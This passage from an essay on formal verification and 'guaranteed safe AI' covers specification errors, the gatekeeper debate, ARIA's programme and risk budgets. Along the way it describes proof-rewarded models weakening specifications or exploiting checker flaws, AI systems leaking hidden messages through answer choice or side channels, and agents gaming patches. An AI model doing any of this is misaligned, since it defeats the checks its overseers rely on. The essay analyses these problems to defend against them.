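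The figure of 1.5% holds only if a model's own mistakes are as easy to find as the deliberate errors in the benchmark. Those errors come from simple rules, and some are obvious. In the Isabelle part, 92% of the faulty statements are just the negation of the correct one, compared with 83% in the Rocq part. A model is more likely to misread the requirement in a plausible way and write something nearly right.

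A judge trained on similar text may find the same misreading plausible. The blind translator doesn't prevent this, because the judge still has to interpret the English requirement. If the author and the judge both assume that "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy of each item, they will agree even if the customer wanted no copies kept of any item that appears more than once.

Agarwal and colleagues took 191 specifications that GPT-5.3-Codex had written, all of which compiled but failed at least one test, and asked the same model whether each was correct. It approved 49 of them, or 26%. If claimcheck missed that share of the 200 faulty specifications in the example, 6.5% of those it confirmed would be faulty. The two experiments used different models, languages and tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to shared mistakes. But Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study of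 hand-labelled, model-written Lean statements, in which translation back into English scored 0.65 on F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, while a judge that saw both texts scored 0.85.

### Putting questions to people

The user knows what the requirement means but may not be able to read the formula, so Lahiri proposes asking about concrete cases. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, the system discards the programs that keep repeated items.

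In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. This small study used benchmark problems and measured judgements about programs, not about full formal specifications. TiCoder also generates no question about an assumption that all the candidate programs share.

Dai and colleagues' pairs of languages can reveal an ambiguity that ordinary sampling would probably miss. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. In the model's direct attempts, 13 specifications required "true" in this case and only two required "false". In one of the two languages, eight out of ten required "false", while in the other all ten required "true". No solver can determine which answer the user wants, but anyone who sees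 the disagreement can ask the user about the empty word.

Lahiri argues from results like these that reliable AI-written software depends more on turning what users want into something a machine can check than on generating better code. The effort can vary with the stakes. A few approved tests may be enough for a small script, while a complete formal description is worth writing for a component that attackers will target. One such project has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from small, self-contained problems, and that it's harder to say what a specification should contain for software with many interacting parts.

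Experts can find errors by reading the whole formula instead of answering questions about examples. Amster and colleagues report that the creators of one benchmark for verified programs read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated. But experts also miss errors. Lahiri describes a specification by GPT-4 for the shared elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had rated "strong". It requires every item in the result to appear in both lists and forbids repeats, but it doesn't require the result to include all the shared items, so an empty list satisfies it, as in the sorting example. An automatic test with altered outputs found the mistake. Reviewers might catch more such errors if, as in claimcheck, they wrote down what a formula means before rereading the requirement.

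### Authors rewarded for accepted proofs

All these error rates come from specifications whose authors weren't trying to get past the check. A model trained to produce verified programs is rewarded when the verifier accepts the result, and weakening the specification may be the easiest way to get it accepted. This is why AlphaVerus includes its search for trivial programs.

Proof assistants were designed for people, usually mathematicians and engineers, who want to know whether a statement is true and gain nothing by deceiving the software. Users can add axioms, which the assistant accepts without proof, and define new notation, which can change what a familiar formula means. Some assistants also let users run their own code during checking. This flexibility helps careful users, but a model trained only to get proofs accepted could learn to exploit it, along with any bug in the checker.

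Engineers can defend against most of this by rechecking the finished proof with a small, separate program and listing every axiom the proof uses. A person still has to read the definitions, as Keles pointed out, and the theorem itself.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a judge will accept a faulty specification. claimcheck misses 5.5% of faulty Dafny specifications. If an author keeps submitting different faulty ones, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.945ⁿ after *n* attempts. This passes 50% at the thirteenth attempt. Training the author on the judge's verdicts can be worse than random retries, because it steers the author toward the kinds of fault the judge overlooks. Developers can therefore hold back some tests and reviewers, and never use their verdicts to train the author or revise its work.

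## What do supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI disagree about?

The proofs described so far concern particular robots, filters and programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to extend the same method to AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among its co-authors. The paper argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence that a system is safe. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

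Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would let an AI system's output affect the world only after a verifier has shown that the output meets a safety specification within a world model. Nobody has to understand the AI system because, like the untrusted networks that write barrier functions, it only makes proposals for the verifier to check.

### The levels

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide "if successfully implemented".

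| Component | Levels that admit learned parts | Top level |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. 2: a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that scientists wrote. 3: causal models that machine learning may have produced, fully audited by experts | No model, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets. 4: a logical formula in which neural networks stand for some concepts. 5: a formula that AI wrote and people audited part by part | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
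| Verifier (0 to 10) | None named; the levels run from testing to proved bounds | A proved bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The network that generated runway images for Katz and colleagues belongs at world-model level 1. The warehouse robot's flag belongs at specification level 4, above a hand-written rule about a few simple properties, which is level 3. This order makes sense if the flag's network recognises people, since a rule about people is worth more than a rule about properties that are easy to write down. But the ranking assumes that the network recognises people, so a higher level isn't evidence that it does.

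Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" for several kinds of result. A verifier may prove that a failure never happens, prove an upper limit on its probability, or estimate that limit by a method that would become exact with unlimited computing time. They write that strong guarantees need verifier level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least measure how much it has left unchecked after a finite time.

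Each of these results holds relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say so, and in a footnote they allow for a small chance of model error at each step, much like the transfer bound discussed earlier. Their definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A system whose model omits such an effect doesn't meet the definition, but the omission doesn't show in its proof.

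### Harm that physics rules out

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 17 authors, had made a stronger claim in a 2023 paper on provably safe systems. In a talk about it called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said the aim was to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics", which even a superintelligent AI can't break. He also proposed making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with at least a quantitative safety bound.

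The argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find, and Tegmark notes that a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. This is a good reason to trust the theorem. But a proof that harm is impossible needs more than the laws of physics, which don't define people or injuries. It also needs a description of the machine, its initial surroundings, and the physical events that count as harm. For example, the laws of physics limit how hard the warehouse robot can brake but don't determine whether the shape two metres ahead is a person.

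Tegmark's own demonstration avoided this difficulty because addition has an exact definition to check a program against. The team trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into a Python program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly.

In a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) focused on software for which people write the specification and AI writes both the program and the proof. In tests, this worked for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, and newer models probably do better. Tegmark's group is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. The guarantees still depend on the computer running the program correctly and on the specification matching what people intended, but they don't need a physical model of harm.

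### Large networks are too complicated to verify

Some critics doubt that the theorems can be proved at all. Ayushi Agarwal argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) that nobody can formally certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. For any non-trivial alignment property, deciding whether a simple feedforward network always satisfies it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer for every system.

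In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more practical objection, arguing that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on random inputs.

Supporters largely agree that large models are intractable to verify. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) but says that the proposal requires no proof about such models. Omohundro makes the same point in a comment on Ammann's post and describes a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world. The AI system must submit a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper blocks any solution whose proof fails.

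This also answers most of Agarwal's argument as it applies to gatekeepers. No procedure settles every case of an undecidable problem, but a gatekeeper doesn't need one, because it can block any solution that comes without a proof. For example, no program can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. The drawback is that a gatekeeper will also block safe solutions for which the AI system finds no proof.

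Supporters want to prove a theorem about the output, so the two sides don't disagree about the theorem on large networks. Hatfield-Dodds has another objection, which still applies to the small networks an output might contain. Computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not describe the network that runs. Exact arithmetic is a bridging assumption, but engineers can remove it by including the rounding in the proof.

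### A proof describes a model and not the world

Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 critique Ammann quotes, argues that physics, biology and society have no complete set of rules for deriving what will happen, so any guarantee will be about a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had verified that the onboard software would run as designed but had proved nothing about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have caused a crash.

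Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything the real system can do and probably much that it can't. A proof that holds for everything the model allows therefore also holds for the real system.

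The warehouse robot shows what this costs. The earlier proof assumed that nobody steps out from behind a rack. A more cautious model could let a person appear 1 metre ahead at any moment, walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. With the same brakes and the same 0.2-second delay, the robot and the person together cover

v²/4 + 0.95v + 0.3 metres

before a robot travelling at *v* metres per second stops. To keep this below 1 metre, the robot has to stay under about 0.63 metres per second, less than a third of its former top speed. If a person could appear 30 centimetres away, the robot could never move, because the person would reach it before the brakes acted.

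Nobody in this exchange disputes that a proof about a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything the real system might do, carries over to the world. They disagree about whether anyone can build an overapproximation of a complicated environment that is both sound and useful. A comment evidently by Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that this is feasible "risible". Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulator, which represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot learned to beat most people, but as Ammann notes, nobody had proved a limit on the simulator's error. The example doesn't settle the disagreement, because a model can be good enough for winning at table tennis and still leave out dangers that a safety proof would have to cover.

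Ammann would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. The same critic praises monitoring but asks why anyone with a guarantee would need it. The guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can detect when some of its conditions fail. But it helps only if the robot still has time to act, which it would not if someone stepped out 30 centimetres ahead.

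#### Data about the starting state

Dickson also argues that even a perfect set of rules would need detailed data about the present, and nobody can collect that data for a human brain or body. Ammann replies that only a precise prediction needs precise data. A proof can start from ranges of values, as the earlier barrier proofs did by covering boxes of starting states.

This reply is convincing for quantities that an instrument can measure. If a thermometer is accurate to within one degree, the proof can cover every temperature within one degree of the reading. The reply is less convincing when the starting state includes whether a person is nearby, because no useful range covers the missed detections discussed earlier.

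#### Whether the proof belongs to this machine

Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, with no manufacturing faults or hidden changes. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, and admits that these require trustworthy hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose proving properties of the hardware too, and building sensors that erase their own secret keys when someone tampers with them. These measures narrow the assumption that the manufactured device matches its description and make it easier to test, but someone still has to compare the two.

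### Proving that DNA is harmless

The sharpest disagreement concerns machines that synthesise DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted these machines to prove that each sequence is safe for people, and estimated that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson added that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole body in molecular detail. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has tens of trillions of cells.

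Omohundro and Ammann replied with different, much narrower properties. Dalrymple later gave a still narrower one in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Source | What someone would prove | What people would still have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | The risk that a sequence has harmful uses is below a set limit | How molecular structure relates to disease |
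| Omohundro's comment | The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | That the listed sequences are safe |
| Ammann's reply | None of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell | How those proteins interact with every protein on the surface of human cells |
| Dalrymple, 2026 | An automated factory makes only protective equipment, such as masks | That the equipment protects people |

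Omohundro's version is by far the easiest to prove, because a computer only has to compare two strings of letters. A biosafety board would decide which sequences go on the list, so the proof covers none of the biological judgement. The machine would also reject every useful new sequence until the board had approved it.

Ammann's version would require modelling only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. It would reject some helpful gene therapies, as Ammann acknowledges, and it is still too hard for current science. It covers only viruses, whereas the 2024 specification also covers toxic chemicals.

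Omohundro wrote that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. But the 2024 paper, which they both signed, gives the example of an agent that can verify whether a given sequence's risk stays below a limit. Hatfield-Dodds's objection to that example is good, but it has little force against an approved list. The two sides are discussing different theorems, and the narrower ones are more plausible because they leave people to decide more of what counts as harmful.

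Omohundro argues that AI developers could choose designs that are easy to verify, and that doing so would be ordinary engineering. Chip designers likewise follow design rules that keep a chip within the range they understand, so they don't have to analyse every circuit that could exist.

### Safety in open-ended settings

A related objection is that no specification can express what people mean by safety in an open environment, where new kinds of events keep occurring. Ammann answers that a specification needs to describe only which states are unacceptable in one setting. The verifier only has to show that, over a short period, the system stays in states from which a simpler backup controller can recover it, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe. The system checks a step or two ahead and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

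For the braking robot, the backup is full braking, and recovery is possible wherever the barrier function *h* is at least zero. This makes the theorem much simpler, but it still needs a definition of harm, because "recover" means returning to states that someone has defined as safe.

Ammann also limits the method's scope to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids and supply chains. It's a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open. The examples in the 2024 paper went beyond that scope and included a medical adviser that must "precisely diagnose diseases" and an agent that would stabilise the climate.

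According to the comment attributed above to Hatfield-Dodds, advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it's necessary, though the two arguments often come from different advocates. This criticism doesn't concern any theorem or assumption, since a proof about a power grid can be valid and valuable without protecting anyone from an AI system that manipulates people through conversation.

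#### Answers that leave no choice

For AI systems that might manipulate people or hide messages in their work, supporters propose requiring the system to prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If instead 1,000 designs met the specification, its choice among them could carry about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Over 1,000 such answers, it could send about 10,000 bits, enough for a page of text at one byte per letter.

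In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple explained how an engineer might make an answer unique. The specification for a mask could set the mask's cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. Dalrymple estimated that tasks with unique answers produce 5% to 12% of GDP, but did not explain the calculation. The method would also require that people can reliably audit what counts as a hazard in each case.

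A unique answer can still be harmful if the specification is wrong. A reader of Ammann's post also pointed out that an AI system might send information through the time or energy it uses to answer. The one-bit limit is a theorem about the content of the answer, so applying it to everything people can observe requires assuming that no such side channel exists.

### What "guarantee" promises

Dickson accuses advocates of expecting zero failure rates for complex systems in the physical world, and says that rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. Ammann calls this a false choice because it leaves out proved limits, such as "at most a 1% chance that this part exceeds 15 degrees", which are weaker than certainty but stronger than an estimate. Ammann adds that the approach doesn't guarantee "100% safety".

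The disagreement is partly about whom Dickson is criticising. Tegmark promised in his talk that harm would be impossible, while the 2024 paper allows for probabilities throughout. But a proved 1% limit on the risk of harm holds only if the model is right. If there is a 5% chance that the model is seriously wrong, the real risk could be nearly 6%, because the proof sets no limit in that case. A reader who sees "guaranteed: at most 1%" may well overlook this extra risk.

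Probabilities also mean less when someone is trying to cause a failure. A controller that fails in 1% of ordinary situations may fail every time against an attacker who can choose the situation. Dalrymple and colleagues use this argument against testing, and it applies equally to a proved average failure rate. A guarantee against attackers has to hold for everything they might do.

A commenter on Ammann's post who works on the approach called "guaranteed" a misnomer and sees the method as one of several imperfect layers of protection. Supporters and critics could agree on every proof and assumption and still disagree about the name.

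### Whether the proof only moves the problem

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model and a specification only shift the safety problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can dispute them. This is an advantage when the model is a set of equations or a causal model that experts have read. It largely disappears at world-model level 1 and specification level 4, where people have to assume that an opaque network is right and can't dispute its definition of a person by reading it.

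Supporters also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose, using a model that people can check.

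Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers would limit themselves to AI tools that only answer formal questions. Such tools would do worse than machine learning at the tasks it does best, and anyone could turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. Omohundro agrees that turning a tool into an agent is easy and concludes that the world's infrastructure needs its own gatekeepers. This dispute is about adoption rather than proofs, because a gatekeeper protects only the systems whose owners install one.

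### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas also depended on widespread adoption. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described the aim as combining scientific world models with proofs to create "gatekeeper" AI. ARIA intended to give £18 million of the money to a single organisation to develop the machine learning for this.

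ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why Dalrymple cancelled that award in November 2025. General-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would more likely than not select nobody.

Ammann, now the director, published a new programme thesis in May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*. One reason it gives for the change is again the speed of AI progress, and the £18 million now goes towards open-source tools for modelling and proof. The other is that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead.

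ARIA adds on its programme page that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications but let the existing projects finish.

The programme now begins with cybersecurity. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, the call is for machine-checked proofs of key security properties, with £2 million to £3 million set aside for a team of professional attackers to test the results. The attackers can look for mistaken assumptions behind the proofs, like those Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems.

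Choosing software concedes part of the critics' case, since it requires modelling less physics and no biology. But Ammann had already called secure software one of the method's most valuable uses in the 2025 reply, and energy, transport and medical devices remain goals in the 2026 thesis. The thesis suggests that in fields such as climate modelling and epidemiology, verifiers may have to check a model for consistency rather than correctness.

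The thesis is close to Hatfield-Dodds's argument about the role of people. As AI systems produce more proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, is therefore funding tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

#### Dalrymple's later position

Dalrymple, now a technical adviser to the programme, said in the July 2026 interview that the original plan was still technically possible but that its premise had failed. The plan required everyone with enough computing power to use AI safely, and Dalrymple no longer thinks that governments and companies will agree to this, partly because China is trying to make its own advanced chips. Dalrymple now expects both rogue and well-behaved AI systems, and wants the tools to help the well-behaved ones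 prove things to each other and cooperate in defence.

Dalrymple now sets stricter conditions for a world model than the lower levels of the 2024 scale do. The model's assumptions must be explicit scientific theories that people can understand. A neural network may appear in the proof only if the proof also bounds the network's error against those theories, as when a network approximates known equations. The result would then hold "if science is true". Dalrymple thinks auditing such a model could take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

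It is unsettled how much of that help people could trust. Dalrymple puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%, largely because of a belief that recent models are becoming wise, but admits having no way to convey the evidence for it. Ammann's thesis assumes that AI agents can speed up the work without people trusting them blindly, and lists as an open question how far this depends on the agents being aligned and reliable.

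## How can a conditional guarantee become an end-to-end assurance?

In the last section, a proved 1% limit on risk became nearly 6% once there was a 5% chance that the model was wrong. The same addition works for any list of assumptions. Let H be the event that the robot harms someone, and let A be the event that every assumption behind its proof is true. Then

P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A)

The proof limits P(H | A), the probability of harm when all the assumptions hold. P(not A) is the probability that at least one of them fails. The sum of these two probabilities is an upper bound on the total probability of harm, because it counts every failed assumption as harm. P(not A) is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, even if the failures are related, so engineers can assign each assumption a share of a risk budget.

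Take a single encounter between the warehouse robot and a person. Suppose a verifier has proved a limit of one in a billion, the network misses the person in one encounter in 10,000, and the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the specification is wrong. If every other assumption is certain, the budget is

0.000000001 + 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.010100001

| Improvement | New total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
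| A proof 1,000 times stronger | 0.010100000001 | 0.00001% |
| Missed detections ten times rarer | 0.010010001 | 0.9% |
| A tenth of the doubt about the specification | 0.001100001 | 89% |

The stronger proof might take years of work, and it would change almost nothing.

### A doubt that every copy shares

The one in 10,000 is a frequency, which engineers can estimate by counting missed detections. The 1% is a degree of belief, because the specification is either right or wrong and the engineers are unsure which. They might base the 1% on a measured rate, such as the share of faulty specifications that get past a review, but that rate describes a large collection of specifications rather than the single one the robot uses.

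The difference matters for a fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots each meet people 100 times a day. Their networks miss about ten people a day, in different places and for different reasons. Suppose also that the specification forbids contact only with people in front of the robot, and one encounter in 1,000 ends with a robot reversing into someone. Every robot has this fault, so the fleet hits about 100 people a day until someone corrects it. If the chance of such a fault is 1%, the expected number is one person a day, but the actual number would be either zero or about 100. A backup robot wouldn't help, because it would follow the same specification.

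Experience reduces this doubt only for faults that appear often. If the fault harms someone in one encounter in 1,000, then by Bayes' rule 3,000 harmless encounters should lower the engineers' 1% doubt to about 0.05%. If it harms someone in one encounter in a million, the same experience leaves the 1% almost unchanged.

### Recording evidence and doubts

An assurance case is a written argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda, recommend that it also state the assumptions under which each piece of evidence remains valid. With invented entries, part of the robot's case might look like this:

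| Assumption | Evidence | Known doubt | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s² | Tests on the warehouse floor | Nobody tested a wet floor | New tyres or a heavier load |
| People walk no faster than 1.5 m/s | Timed recordings of staff | People run in an emergency | A change in how staff work |
| The flag goes up within 3.5 metres of a person | 30,000 encounters without a miss | Few involved anyone crouching | A retrained network or new lighting |
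| The specification forbids every dangerous contact | Tests and expert reading | The testers and readers used the same list of hazards | An accident that the specification allows |

Zheng and colleagues warn against combining proofs, statistics and field observations into one confidence score, because these kinds of evidence support a claim in different ways. The total of 0.0101 is such a score, so a risk budget is more informative if readers can see its separate entries.

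The last column matters because systems change after approval. According to Zheng and colleagues, a shift in the data can invalidate the calibration behind one of a system's thresholds, though it doesn't necessarily make the system unsafe. If a new component keeps the same contract with its neighbours, engineers may need to recheck only that component. A change in what the network passes to the rest of the system can undermine several claims.

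Regulators already ask for some of this evidence. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions a learned component will operate in and to bound the gap between its performance in training and in use. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, since evidence about a fixed network still describes it later. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan for later changes to a learned component, and changes that follow an authorised plan don't need a new application. Zheng and colleagues think that approval based only on a snapshot before deployment is a poor match for systems that change, and they list the mapping from formal proofs to industrial safety standards as a research topic.

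### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor checks an assumption while the system operates. Zheng and colleagues point out that some assumptions can't be monitored directly because they depend on future events, on physical states that no sensor measures, or on calculations that take too long. The robot can't check whether it has missed a person, because it would first have to detect that person. Its monitors have to check something related instead, and each monitor relies on assumptions of its own.

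| What the monitor does | What it can reveal | What it must itself assume |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the braking ordered with the braking measured | Worn brakes or a slippery floor | The speed sensor is right even when the wheels slide, and ordinary braking reveals the fault before an emergency |
| Compares recent images with the calibration images | Distribution shift | Dangerous changes affect the features it compares, and enough images arrive before someone gets hurt |
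| Reads the network's estimate of its own uncertainty | Unfamiliar images | The network is uncertain when it is wrong |
| Compares the camera with a laser scanner | A person whom one of them missed | The two seldom miss the same person |
| Collects reports of near misses | A wrong specification | People notice near misses and report them |

Testing usually determines the threshold at which a monitor intervenes. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold provides empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee, even if a verifier has proved the monitor's logic correct. The threshold also affects how often false alarms stop the robot. If the image monitor raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000, and the robot takes 20 images a second, the robot will stop about every 50 seconds.

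A monitor that catches 90% of missed detections in time would reduce that line of the budget from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. It would not reduce the 1% allotted to errors in the specification, because a monitor derived from a wrong specification checks for the wrong conditions.

### A verified controller to fall back on

A monitor needs something safe to switch to. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, which has the same kind of simple, verified backup controller that Ammann proposed. The backup controller takes over when the monitored conditions fail, and might brake, hover or continue at low speed.

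The proof then assumes that the monitor reacts in time, that the fallback can still recover from the state it inherits, and that the fallback doesn't depend on the component that has just failed. The warehouse robot's fallback is full braking, which doesn't need the camera once it has started. But if only the camera can trigger braking, failing to detect a person is as dangerous as before. Simplex therefore still depends on detecting the hazard, even though it doesn't require trusting the learned controller's choice of actions.

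### A second sensor

Suppose the camera's network misses one person in 10,000 and a laser scanner misses one in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 10 million encounters. In general,

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(scanner misses, given that the camera missed)

If 1% of the camera's misses happen because a rack hides the person from both sensors, the joint miss rate is at least one in a million, ten times what it would be if the sensors' misses were independent.

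Engineers can measure the conditional probability that the scanner misses a person only on encounters where the camera has already missed them. To show with 95% confidence that this probability is at most 1%, they need about 300 camera misses, with the scanner detecting the person every time. Collecting those takes about 3 million encounters, as many as they would need to establish the joint rate directly. Staging difficult cases would produce camera misses faster, but the engineers would then have to show that these misses resemble real ones.

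Using sensors that work differently can make shared failures less likely. For example, a scanner that measures distance with light doesn't rely on training data, so gaps in that data can't make it fail, but it still can't detect objects behind a rack.

### Reviewing a generated specification in stages

None of these measures corrects a wrong specification. Zheng and colleagues treat one that a language model wrote as a proposal, which should carry a record of its sources, its assumptions and the checks it has passed. They give "maintain a safe distance" as an example of a requirement that has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context. For the robot, the checks they list could run in this order:

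1. A parser and type checker reject malformed formulas, such as one that compares a distance with a speed.
2. A solver checks that some behaviour can satisfy the rules, and that they don't contradict each other.
3. Engineers check whether the machine can comply. A rule that the robot must stop within half a metre of the flag going up fails here, because the robot needs 1.4 metres at top speed.
4. A reviewer traces every clause to a sentence in the source, and every requirement in the source to a clause.
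5. Testers compare the specification with what happens in simulation and in the warehouse.
6. People who know the work decide whether the rules express what they want.

Two systems that Zheng and colleagues describe could supply tests for the fifth stage. TARGET translates traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and builds simulated driving scenes from it. SAFE does the same with accident reports, including their sketches of the road. Accident reports are especially useful for finding weak specifications because they describe events that the people who wrote the rules may not have foreseen. If a specification allows a reconstructed accident, it is missing something. But a language model also reads the reports, so it can misread an accident in the same way that it misread a rule.

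Nobody has measured how much doubt the whole sequence removes. Two stages that each miss 10% of faulty specifications would together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

### Choosing a property that needs no network

Some properties need no learned predicate. For example, the warehouse robot could stop for any object that its scanner finds within 3.5 metres. It would then stop for coat stands as well as people, but nobody would have to define a person in terms of pixels.

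Software has many such properties. For example, "the program never crashes" has an exact meaning once someone has described the processor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of this kind, produced with the company Theorem, for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are tested by OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on vast numbers of random inputs, a method called fuzzing. Each library has one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that pass these inputs to the library's functions.

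*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method turned 239 harnesses into theorems. The method compiled each harness and its library into one program, with extra checks that crash the program if it misuses memory. Each theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Some harnesses also assert more, for example that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original.

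The theorem assumes that the program runs on a RISC-V processor, in a single thread, and contains all the library code it uses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the model gives the program a fixed amount of memory. The proof covers every operating system response that the model allows, but not problems such as faulty hardware.

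A program automatically combined harnesses that developers had already written with formal models of the processor and of Linux that Theorem supplied. No language model wrote the resulting specification. Claude wrote the proofs, about 600,000 lines for a typical program, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. As with any certificate that a sound checker accepts, nobody has to trust the proofs' author.

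Claude could also patch the library when it found a real bug, and the system then generated a new specification for the patched program. An agent could abuse this by rewriting a program to do nothing, so that it never crashes. According to Lim and colleagues, the system penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. But the theorem for a patched library doesn't apply to the version people had already installed.

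#### What the harnesses leave out

A specification can be weak even if no network wrote it. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data from a stream in pieces. The code should limit each request to the data that remains, but it checks the request against the stream's total length. If a program makes two 40-byte requests to a 64-byte stream, the second starts with 24 bytes left and reads 16 bytes past the end. The harness makes only one request, so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

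They also examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the harnesses used only 22.1% of a library's functions. The theorems therefore don't cover most of the functions in these libraries, though the percentage is a rough measure because some functions matter much more than others.

As a remedy, Lim and colleagues built "verification harnesses" that try any legal sequence of calls and use 89.3% of the functions on average. A language model read each library's code and documentation to work out the rules for which sequences are legal, so a model still wrote part of the specification. Another model judged the rules, and the researchers checked the results by hand in what they called light inspection.

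Their published example shows how easily such a harness can be too narrow. The rule for the stream library allows requests of up to 64 bytes, the size of the buffer. The harness computes the size of each request as the remainder after division by 64, so it never requests more than 63 bytes and excludes the request that the original harness makes. It also stores the stream's length in a single byte, which limits streams to 255 bytes. A proof about this harness would therefore not cover "every well-behaved client", which is what Lim and colleagues intend. They released the harnesses without proofs, as a challenge to others, because proofs about arbitrary sequences of calls are much harder.

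#### Removing conditions one at a time

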